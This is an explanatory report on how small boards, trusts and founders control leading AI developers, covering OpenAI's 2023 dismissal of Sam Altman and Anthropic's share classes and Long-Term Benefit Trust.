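# Accountability and transparency of the small boards that control AI developers

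## How a few people come to control an AI developer

Like any corporation, a company that builds advanced AI is governed by a board of directors, a small group, often of about ten people, with final authority over the company. Managers run the business under a chief executive whom the board appoints and can dismiss. Directors meet periodically to hear reports, approve budgets and executive pay, and vote on changes to the company itself, such as a merger or sale.

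A company's controlling group is the few people whose votes decide who becomes a director, whether they are directors, trustees or founders themselves. The group is one person at Meta and one at SpaceX, the parent of xAI. It is two people at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and about a dozen each at OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that invest in a risky young technology company usually insist on board seats in return. The board answers to the stockholders, and the investors often hold most of the stockholders' votes. If the company does badly and needs more cash, new investors may demand a new board as a condition of investing. The leading AI developers have mostly avoided this kind of supervision, some by putting a nonprofit or a trust in charge of choosing directors, others by giving the founders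 extra votes.

### Which decisions reach the board

A board's clearest power is to choose the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Boards also vote on large deals. OpenAI's directors voted unanimously for the October 2025 restructuring, which changed the legal form of its business. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, Elon Musk controlled both companies.

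It is less clear who controls the release of a new model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group at OpenAI assesses the model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether it is safe enough to release. Directors are involved through the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit that can halt a release. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for such questions to go to Anthropic's board. A board can therefore hold full legal authority over an AI company and never vote on a launch. It then influences the launch through the chief executive it picked and the safety policy it approved, unless it has kept a power to step in.

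Directors usually oversee safety policy rather than approve it, which is a weaker form of control. In its annual proxy statement to shareholders, Alphabet (2026) described how its board oversees strategy, product innovation, acquisitions and major legal exposures. The board added a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. Its directors rely on reports from management, a general weakness of boards, which get most of their information from the people they supervise.

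### The legal building blocks

Five legal devices recur in these companies. The most general is fiduciary duty, which legally requires a director or trustee to make the effort to be informed (care) and to put the interests of the company, mission or trust they serve ahead of their own (loyalty). In an ordinary Delaware company the duty favours the shareholders' returns, though the law gives directors a good deal of leeway (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024, *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*). In a charity it favours the mission. Anyone who sits on both kinds of board owes both duties.

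A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance investors' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. This duty allows directors to give up some profit for the purpose but seldom requires them to. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think a company can easily treat the purpose as a pretext. A company can also give up its PBC status. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023, dropped that status in May 2024, and was still describing itself as a benefit corporation in court a year later.

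A nonprofit has no owners and may not pay out its profits to private individuals. Its board is typically self-perpetuating, which means sitting members choose their successors. A nonprofit with the right to appoint a company's directors is that company's nonprofit parent. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company's parent, the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares after the 2025 restructuring. The Foundation controls the company through special rights to appoint its directors, and a 26% stake would not be enough by itself.

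Anthropic uses a purpose trust, in which trustees look after property for a stated aim. In an ordinary trust, they look after it for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees misbehave. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped to design the arrangement, describes its foundation as a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect some of the company's directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) began with the right to fill one of five board seats and now has the right to fill four of seven.

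The last device is multi-class stock, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet's Class B shares have ten votes each, its Class A shares one, and its Class C shares none. Founders who keep the ten-vote shares can sell a large part of the company and still control it. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of Anthropic stock, only one of them for sale to the public. Stock exchanges call a listed company a controlled company if one holder or group has a majority of the votes for directors, and they exempt it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic and SpaceX both have that status.

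### Accountability and transparency

People in power are accountable when they must explain their decisions to someone who can judge those decisions and impose a consequence. We can test for accountability by asking to whom they answer, for what, and with what consequence. The directors of a venture-backed startup answer to investors for the value of their investment, and can lose their seats. Anthropic's trustees have a more unusual arrangement. They serve one-year terms and elect one another (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so each trustee answers to a handful of colleagues for a mission, and risks not being re-elected.

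Transparency differs from accountability and covers at least three practices. Suppose OpenAI's safety committee halts a model's release. It could publish the decision, its reasons, such as a worrying test result, or its deliberation, including who argued for and against the halt and how each member voted. In November 2023, OpenAI's board published its decision to remove Altman and about a sentence of reasons, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, but did not publish its deliberation.

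A company can be very transparent and still hardly accountable. SpaceX, for example, has told its shareholders in detail why they cannot remove Musk. It is just as possible for people who can hold a company accountable to lack the information they need to judge it. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because so little has to be public.

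### Who elects and who removes

The table shows the position in late 2026. The OpenAI row combines the company's account with the *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group that had opposed the original restructuring plan. Most of the second row comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing. Meta's figure comes from a shareholder proposal, PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, and the last row comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

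| Developer | Controlling group | Who elects the company's directors | Who can remove those directors | Who can remove the controlling group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The board of the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses its own members | The Foundation alone | The Foundation, at any time; also shareholders by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in twelve months | No outside electorate; state attorneys general can act on breaches of duty |
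| Anthropic | The LTBT's trustees, and seven co-founders through a jointly held company, the Founder LLC | The trust elects four of seven; a general vote, 50.1% of it the founders', elects three | The trust, for its four; the other three depend on the general vote | Trustees can decline to re-elect a colleague; other stockholders cannot outvote the founders |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with more than 61% of votes | Shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg | The same | Nobody, while he keeps his majority |
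| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | Larry Page (27.4% of votes) and Sergey Brin (25.3%) | Shareholders, by a majority of the votes present | Shareholders | Nobody, while the two vote together |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk, with about 82% of votes | Holders of ten-vote Class B shares elect 51%; all voting shareholders elect the rest | The holders who elected them | Only Class B holders can remove Musk, and he has more than nine-tenths of those shares |

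OpenAI's page mentions the Foundation's power to replace directors but leaves out the shareholders' power to remove them. The shareholders' power is hard to use. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and staff and other investors 47%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, reaching the required two-thirds would take about nine-tenths of all the other shares, so Microsoft could block it alone. Later share sales will have changed these figures somewhat.

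The OpenAI Foundation's directors can dismiss the company's directors, but most of them sit on both boards. When the restructuring closed, only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano also joined only the Foundation's board, in September 2026. Since the restructuring, the Foundation has also added two bankers, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who sit on both boards.

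Anthropic's trust was one member short at the end of October 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. The four sitting trustees, including former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, were to choose the fifth themselves. The trust's power over one designated seat among its four directors is limited. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for that seat, or its removal of a director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote.

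Control is easier to calculate at the founder-controlled companies. Page and Brin together hold 52.7% of Alphabet's votes, so they can decide a vote if they agree, but other shareholders decide it if they split. Musk can decide SpaceX votes alone. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which pension fund overseers complained that he can be fired only if he votes against himself. EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026) reported that SpaceX and Tesla were still discussing a combination in early December, so the SpaceX row may soon be out of date.

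### To whom should such a board answer?

Every company in the table has insulated its controlling group from ordinary investors to some degree. OpenAI and Anthropic give a public mission as their reason. However, investors would normally notice a failing board and replace it. Keeping them out may make the mission safer, but it leaves open who would deal with a board that is lazy, self-serving or wrong.

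The case for insulating directors from investors is that investors profit when the company moves quickly, while most of the damage from an AI disaster would fall on people who own no shares in it. A board that investors elect therefore has reason to run risks that the public would refuse. Regulation might correct this, but McDonnell and Rozenshtein give several reasons to expect it to struggle: regulators know less than the companies, the companies may capture them, research can move abroad, and governments may want the technology for military use. Self-restraint is therefore a useful second line of defence, but directors can hardly restrain a company if its investors can sack them for trying. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* makes a version of this argument, explaining that the company kept trustees free of any financial interest so that they could weigh the public's interests alongside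 the stockholders'. Investor pressure is a real concern for Anthropic. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that the company will spend its first years on the stock market asking for patience while it burns billions of dollars.

There is some evidence that insulated boards can run companies well. In Denmark, nonprofit foundations own many ordinary businesses, and their self-perpetuating boards have no shareholders who could vote them out or sue. Most of the studies that McDonnell and Rozenshtein review find that these companies do about as well financially as comparable firms, often with somewhat less risk and more stability, although theory predicts waste. Research on their social performance is scarcer but looks favourable. This is decent evidence against the claim that a board must decay without investors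 over it. It is much weaker evidence on whether such a board would stop a profitable but dangerous product, a question McDonnell and Rozenshtein consider open for the AI companies.

The case against insulating directors is that it removes a check on them without replacing it. If they drift from the mission through self-dealing, incompetence or a mistaken idea of what the mission requires, an outsider may have no way to correct them. Frazier called the choice of Anthropic's trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The risk also grows over time. Fried, a critic of OpenAI's structure whom Fortune (2026) interviewed, does not expect the present directors to do anything wild, but he worries about their successors over decades. He cites as a precedent Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that kept a separate board to guard its social mission after Unilever bought it.

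Large investors make a related complaint about founders. The Council of Institutional Investors told SpaceX that unequal voting tends to entrench managers and hurt shareholder value over time, and that extra votes should expire within seven years of a listing unless each class of shareholders votes to keep them (CII 2026). The concern about entrenchment also applies to a trust that guards a company's mission, but the concern about value matters less there, because such a trust exists partly to let the company earn less than it could. Meta's management says Zuckerberg's votes allow a long-term focus, according to Boardroom Alpha, a firm that tracks shareholder votes. The argument for Anthropic's trust is similar, but Meta is an ordinary for-profit company with no public mission for the votes to protect. Freedom from investors allows a board to pursue a mission but does not make the board want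 to pursue one.

A board that investors cannot vote out can still have a profit motive. The OpenAI Foundation holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. Not For Private Gain warns that this may lead the Foundation to favour speed, and could even bias the safety committee's judgement about releases. Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, so they are more fully insulated from the profit motive. But they also lose nothing personally if they manage the company badly, whereas Musk or Zuckerberg would lose a fortune.

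Both cases are strong because they concern different failures. Investors are well placed to punish waste and self-dealing, which cost them money, but not risks that fall on everyone else. If a company stops investors from judging whether it serves its mission, it needs to give someone else that role and the power to act. McDonnell and Rozenshtein list employees, AI safety organisations and the government as groups that could elect or appoint directors. They would let the government fill one or a few seats, but never a majority. A government director would have a stronger claim to represent the public than any trustee, but the government may also want the technology for its armed forces.

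## What happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Within a week he was back at the company, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The episode is unusually well documented for a boardroom dispute, largely because many of the people involved had to testify under oath when Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later sued the company.

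### The board and its powers

OpenAI was already a nonprofit that controlled a profit-making company, and the nonprofit's board governed both. Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The outsiders held no shares in the company, according to the announcement OpenAI (2023) published on the day of the dismissal.

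Investors had very little formal say. TIME explained that the directors had no fiduciary duty to increase shareholders' profits, and that Altman had helped design the structure. Microsoft had invested $13 billion without getting a seat on the board.

Dismissing Altman required four of the board's six votes, so the three outsiders needed an insider to join them, and Sutskever did. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he testified in October 2025 that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman, but the balance changed when several directors left in quick succession, for different reasons.

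### Six days in November

On Thursday, November 16, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). They held a virtual meeting the next day, and Sutskever told Altman about the decision.

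In their public announcement, the directors gave one reason for dismissing Altman: after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for them to do their job. They did not say what he had concealed or misstated, or whether it concerned safety, money or something else. They used most of the rest of the announcement to praise Murati and restate OpenAI's mission.

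The directors announced that Brockman would no longer chair the board but would stay at the company. He quit within hours, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people were leaving, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had received no warning. "Surprises are bad," he told an interviewer the following Monday, according to Fortune (2023), and he signalled that Microsoft would want changes to OpenAI's governance.

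Altman spent the weekend negotiating his return. At a meeting after the dismissal, senior executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without him, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever disagreed, though he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. Toner's position was unlikely to reassure employees, but it makes sense for a director of a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit humanity, not to keep one company alive.

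Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders on the Saturday or Sunday about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He opposed the proposal, but remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. He did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The talks ended almost at once because of practical obstacles that he could not identify.

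The negotiations with Altman failed on Sunday. In a second statement, slightly fuller than the first, the directors said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They again gave no examples. They also made Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. He replaced Murati, who by then was working to bring Altman back.

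By Monday morning Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research team, and OpenAI's employees were signing an open letter to the board. Tech Monitor (2023) reported an early count of 505 signatures from about 700 employees. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed by the end of the day.

The signatories told the directors that they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI". They wanted every current director to resign, two new lead independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and the return of Altman and Brockman. According to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023), they wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for all of them. Murati's name was first on the letter. Sutskever,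 who had told Altman of the dismissal three days earlier, also signed, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in it. The other three directors still resisted the demands.

On Tuesday, November 21, the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined him. Altman did not regain a board seat until March 2024. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that three of the four directors who approved the dismissal resigned, whereas TIME reports two of three, probably because it left out Sutskever, who had changed sides.

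### The law firm's review

The new board set up a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8, 2023 to review what had happened. WilmerHale's lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and conducted "dozens of interviews" with former directors, executives, advisers and other witnesses. OpenAI has never said exactly how many interviews there were. The company announced the results in March 2024 and released a summary of a few paragraphs, but did not publish the report.

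Some of the findings favour the old board. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and believed the dismissal would ease internal management problems. It also judged that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. Taylor, by then chair of the board, said the review had found that the directors acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

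WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people and companies most affected, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman a chance to respond to their concerns. They had not foreseen that removing him would destabilise the company. WilmerHale traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman. It ruled out other suspected causes, such as worries about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers.

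WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is weaker than it may seem, because boards can dismiss a chief executive they no longer trust and hardly ever have to show that they had no choice. Likewise, the finding that the statement accurately gave the directors' reasons does not establish whether those reasons were correct. Four months after the crisis, the public knew that the directors had stopped trusting Altman but still had no example of what he had done to lose their trust.

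Taylor and Summers, who hired WilmerHale, were in an awkward position because they owed their seats to the settlement that ended the crisis. The employees' letter had also proposed Taylor by name. None of this shows that they steered the review, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But the full report is unpublished, so outsiders have to rely on the committee's account of it.

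The board announced reforms alongside the summary, including new governance guidelines, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. The hotline addressed a gap, because the complaints that led to the dismissal had reached the directors through private conversations and a disappearing email.

### What came out under oath

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's founding mission. Lawyers for both Musk and OpenAI questioned witnesses about the board's dismissal of Altman, first in depositions and then at the trial in 2026, although the jury did not have to decide whether the board had been right to dismiss him.

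Toner described the grounds for the dismissal as "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause. Ortutay and O'Brien report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) that she said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial, write that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Field adds that Altman had also allegedly lied or left things out about OpenAI's safety processes and his own stake in its startup fund.

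Much of the evidence came from a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the three outside directors. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

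Sutskever's answers under questioning showed that the memo rested on thin research. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He had repeated, without checking, her claims about why Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run, and about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe. He had not spoken to several colleagues whom the memo named as witnesses, and as far as he knew no other director had discussed doing so. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge was in such matters.

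One allegation in Sutskever's memo did get first-hand support. Murati testified that Altman had told her that, according to OpenAI's legal department, a new model did not need to go before the company's internal safety board. Asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had compared his account with that of Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, and the two did not match. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

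Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

WilmerHale ruled out product safety as a cause of the dismissal, yet some of the alleged deceptions concerned safety procedures. Both can be true, because directors may believe that a chief executive has misled colleagues about a safety review without believing that the product is dangerous. Murati called her concerns "completely management related". The summary's wording could still lead readers to think that safety had nothing to do with the dispute, but the testimony does not support that conclusion.

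Accounts also differ on who began the process. Early press reports described Sutskever as the organiser, and Toner also said it began when Sutskever approached her. Sutskever testified that the outside directors, most likely D'Angelo, asked him to write the memo after they had all talked. By some accounts, Murati had started the discussions before any of them. She had given Altman a written list of complaints about his management as early as September 2022.

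Murati's role is the hardest to establish. Toner testified that talking to Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, but that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team so. Toner also said that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and that Murati had not grasped that her own support would legitimise it. On the Sunday and Monday, Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman and told him she hoped Nadella could "help undo this".

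The directors publicly stood by their decision, but it is unclear how firm they were. In a message to Murati, Altman asked why they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

Sutskever's testimony calls for some caution because he gave the deposition almost two years after the events, still had a financial interest in OpenAI, and assumed that OpenAI was paying his lawyers. But much of what he admitted was embarrassing to him, which makes it more believable.

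### Why the board lost

Nobody had the legal power to make these directors resign. They gave way anyway, and the evidence points to several causes.

The directors lost support because they did not explain the dismissal. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers about their reasons and guessed at "jealousies". An investor who hears no good reason for a dismissal has nothing to weigh against the danger of losing the staff. But a lack of explanation cannot explain why Murati and Sutskever signed the letter, since they knew more than almost anyone. Murati had supplied much of the evidence, and she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Sutskever had written the memo. Publishing a few concrete examples on the Friday might have kept enough of the other 745 signatories undecided, but no evidence settles this. The directors would also have had trouble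 publishing their best examples, because these came from an executive who did not want to be associated with them.

The evidence of poor preparation is stronger, since WilmerHale and Sutskever agree on it. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. The directors named an interim chief executive without making sure she would defend the decision, and they had no plan for dealing with OpenAI's largest investor. In the directors' defence, a full inquiry would have meant interviewing Altman's subordinates, and if Sutskever was right about Altman, Altman would have heard of it and stopped it. But the directors could have secured a committed successor, or drafted a fuller statement, without alerting anyone else.

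Employees also had money at stake. They held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion, and a pending sale would have let them turn some of those shares into cash. After the crisis, OpenAI gave them an extra month to opt in. If the company had collapsed, they would have lost much of that wealth. This gave them a motive to sign but does not show how many acted on it. A person might have signed to protect a payout, out of loyalty to Altman, out of anger at how the directors had behaved, or to avoid being one of the last 23 who had not. The financial explanation does not fit Sutskever well. According to evidence unsealed before the trial, his vested shares were worth about $4 billion, yet he voted for the dismissal. He testified that he was not worried about his equity that weekend and changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed.

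Microsoft had no vote, but it could offer every employee a job. That offer let staff threaten to leave together and keep working for Altman, rather than scatter among competitors or start again. Microsoft was also involved in the bargaining over the board. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was urging the other directors to accept, and jurors later saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed new directors. Reports from the time disagree about how hard Microsoft pushed. Fortune (2023) described investors, led by Microsoft, pressing for a new board, while the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported only that Microsoft would not oppose Altman's return. Nadella testified that he had feared staff would leave en masse, so some of the pressure from investors was probably a reaction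 to pressure from employees.

The staff's threat to leave, which Microsoft's job offer made credible, seems enough to explain why the directors gave in. They could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have had few employees and doubtful funding. The board's poor preparation and failure to explain its reasons better account for how the revolt grew to 97% of the staff in three days. No one knows whether a board that prepared well and published its case would have survived, and how much such a board protects the public depends heavily on the answer.

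Employees and investors held the directors accountable for the dismissal, even though no investor could vote them out. But these employees and investors had strong reasons to care about the company's survival, and none of them had the job of deciding whether the dismissal served OpenAI's mission. In The Economist in 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that without external oversight, self-regulation of this kind "will end up unenforceable", especially when the potential profits are immense, and that governments must therefore take an active role. They lost this dispute, so they are not neutral about it. Outside oversight might have given them an ally against Microsoft and the staff, but they would still have had to check the claims in Sutskever's memo themselves.

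## Who appoints and removes the people in control

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff and investors forced out directors they had no legal right to remove. They succeeded because they could threaten the company's survival, but few disputes go that far. In an ordinary disagreement, the side that chooses the directors wins. Anthropic's rules for choosing directors are unusually elaborate, and the company rewrote them for its Nasdaq listing in November 2026.

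### Anthropic's five classes of stock

In most companies, a share gives its owner both a claim on profits and a vote. Anthropic has divided these rights among five classes of stock. Class A and Class N carry the same claim on profits, while the other three classes carry only voting rights.

| Class | Who holds it | What the holders vote on | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share and 49.9% of the total between them | No end date |
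| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | Holders lose it if they join a competitor |
| F | The Founder LLC (a single share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the total | Ends once fewer than three co-founders have been in the LLC for 90 days |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires it |
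| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | The election and removal of four of the seven directors | No end date |

General matters are those that stockholders vote on as a whole, such as shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. The public can buy only Class A stock. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warned these buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

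Some of Anthropic's largest investors have no general vote. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the listing and Google 13.4%, and that both hold Class N shares. Seven technology companies, including Google, bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the public one. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, so they can rely on contracts instead of votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes one contract, filed with Anthropic's prospectus, that lets Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Zinner cautions that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. However, Microsoft helped decide who sat on OpenAI's board in 2023 even though it had no vote there.

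The Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot form a majority, the LLC's votes generally follow the split among Class A votes, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). With seven members, a yes-or-no vote can deadlock only if someone abstains. A deadlock becomes more likely if a founder leaves, because the remaining six could split evenly.

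The founders can keep this power while owning very little of the company. Each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the controlling vote. If three founders did that and the other four left the LLC, the three would together own about 14 million shares, less than 0.1% of Anthropic, and would still control 50.1% of the general vote. Recipients of donated shares also don't always get to vote them. Rijo found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charities.

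### One proposal, two outcomes

Suppose a stockholder proposes that Anthropic pay for an outside audit of its safety testing, and 90% of Class A votes support it. If the founders use the Class F share to oppose it, total support is 0.9 × 49.9%, or 44.9%, and the proposal fails. If the founders deadlock, the LLC has to divide its 50.1% in the same proportion as the Class A votes, so total support is 90% and the proposal passes.

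In practice, opponents of the founders would struggle to get even 44.9%, because the founders also hold Class A votes. The Public Benefit Fund's 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, so there are roughly 17 billion shares in total, and the founders own about a tenth of them. Amazon, Google and the fund together own about a third of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. The founders must therefore hold at least one in seven of the Class A votes. If they cast all of these against the audit, support could not exceed about 43%.

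Even a unanimous vote of Anthropic's other stockholders could not remove Reed Hastings, the Netflix co-founder whom the trust elected to the board. Only the holder of the Class T stock can remove a director whom the trust elected, and that holder is the trust. To remove Hastings, the other stockholders would have to persuade the trustees or get rid of the trust.

### The trustees and the seven board seats

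When loops described the board in early October 2026, before the listing, ordinary stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Hastings, the former White House official Chris Liddell, and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was empty. Now that the company is listed, the general vote fills the three seats that do not belong to the trust, so the founders can fill them alone.

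Jay Kreps had resigned his board seat in May, and the trustees had still not replaced him. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three others, and the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie. For several months, the trust lacked the board majority it was entitled to.

The trust has places for five trustees. Sitting trustees fill vacancies by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee, and Zinner adds that trustees can serve any number of one-year terms. The trust is therefore as self-perpetuating as a charity's board. Three trustees who agree can choose their colleagues and, through the trust, most of Anthropic's directors. Because terms are short, trustees can easily drop a colleague who is lazy or incompetent, or one who keeps disagreeing with them, by not re-electing that person.

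A group that chooses its own members can also drift from its original purpose. Anthropic described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, among other fields. The four trustees in October 2026 were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may suit a body whose main job is to pick directors, but trustees without a background in AI safety may struggle to judge how well those directors handle safety.

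The founders also have some contact with the trust's work through Daniela Amodei, who sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (a Reuters report). The committee hears of new trustees in advance and can challenge the trust's choice for one designated board seat.

Anthropic has also planned for when the founders leave. Once the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year for a three-year term. Companies once used such staggered boards to fend off hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have since dropped them. Class A shareholders would then hold the whole general vote, but that vote would still elect only three directors. If each group contained one of those three seats, a hostile investor would have to win elections in three successive years to take them all, and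 would still be outnumbered by the four directors the trust chose. Most of the founders' power would pass to the trustees, whereas at most founder-led companies it passes to investors. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point.

### Who can amend or end the trust

In a 2023 account for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who helped design the trust described three ways to amend it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, which it now has. A supermajority of stockholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent, which the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" that protected stockholders against the trustees. The required supermajority was to grow over time, as the technology became more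 powerful and commitment to the mission mattered more.

The company's charter did not contain the failsafe. loops found that the charter in force before the listing allowed Class T stock to become ordinary stock only if the trust consented and supermajorities of several classes of stockholders approved. He concluded that any power to override the trustees must be in the trust's agreement, which was still private. Anthropic filed that agreement with its prospectus a few weeks later.

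Accounts differ on who can now use this power. Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" with which a supermajority of stockholders can end the trust and remove the directors it appointed. Mowshowitz, after reading the October prospectus, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These accounts may be compatible, because the founders now have the largest block of votes and Class E gives employees a say on certain questions. But Fried and Reiter present the switch as protection for outside investors, whereas in Mowshowitz's account the founders and employees would use it.

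Outside investors' power to end the trust depends on whether the founders' special votes count towards the supermajority. The lawyers wrote in 2023, before the Class F share existed, and Fried and Reiter do not discuss it, so neither account resolves this. If the votes do count, outside investors can never end the trust against the founders' wishes, because all the Class A votes together come to 49.9%. The founders would also need support from Class A shareholders. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would need about half of the Class A votes on top of their own 50.1%, and if it were 85%, they would need about 70%.

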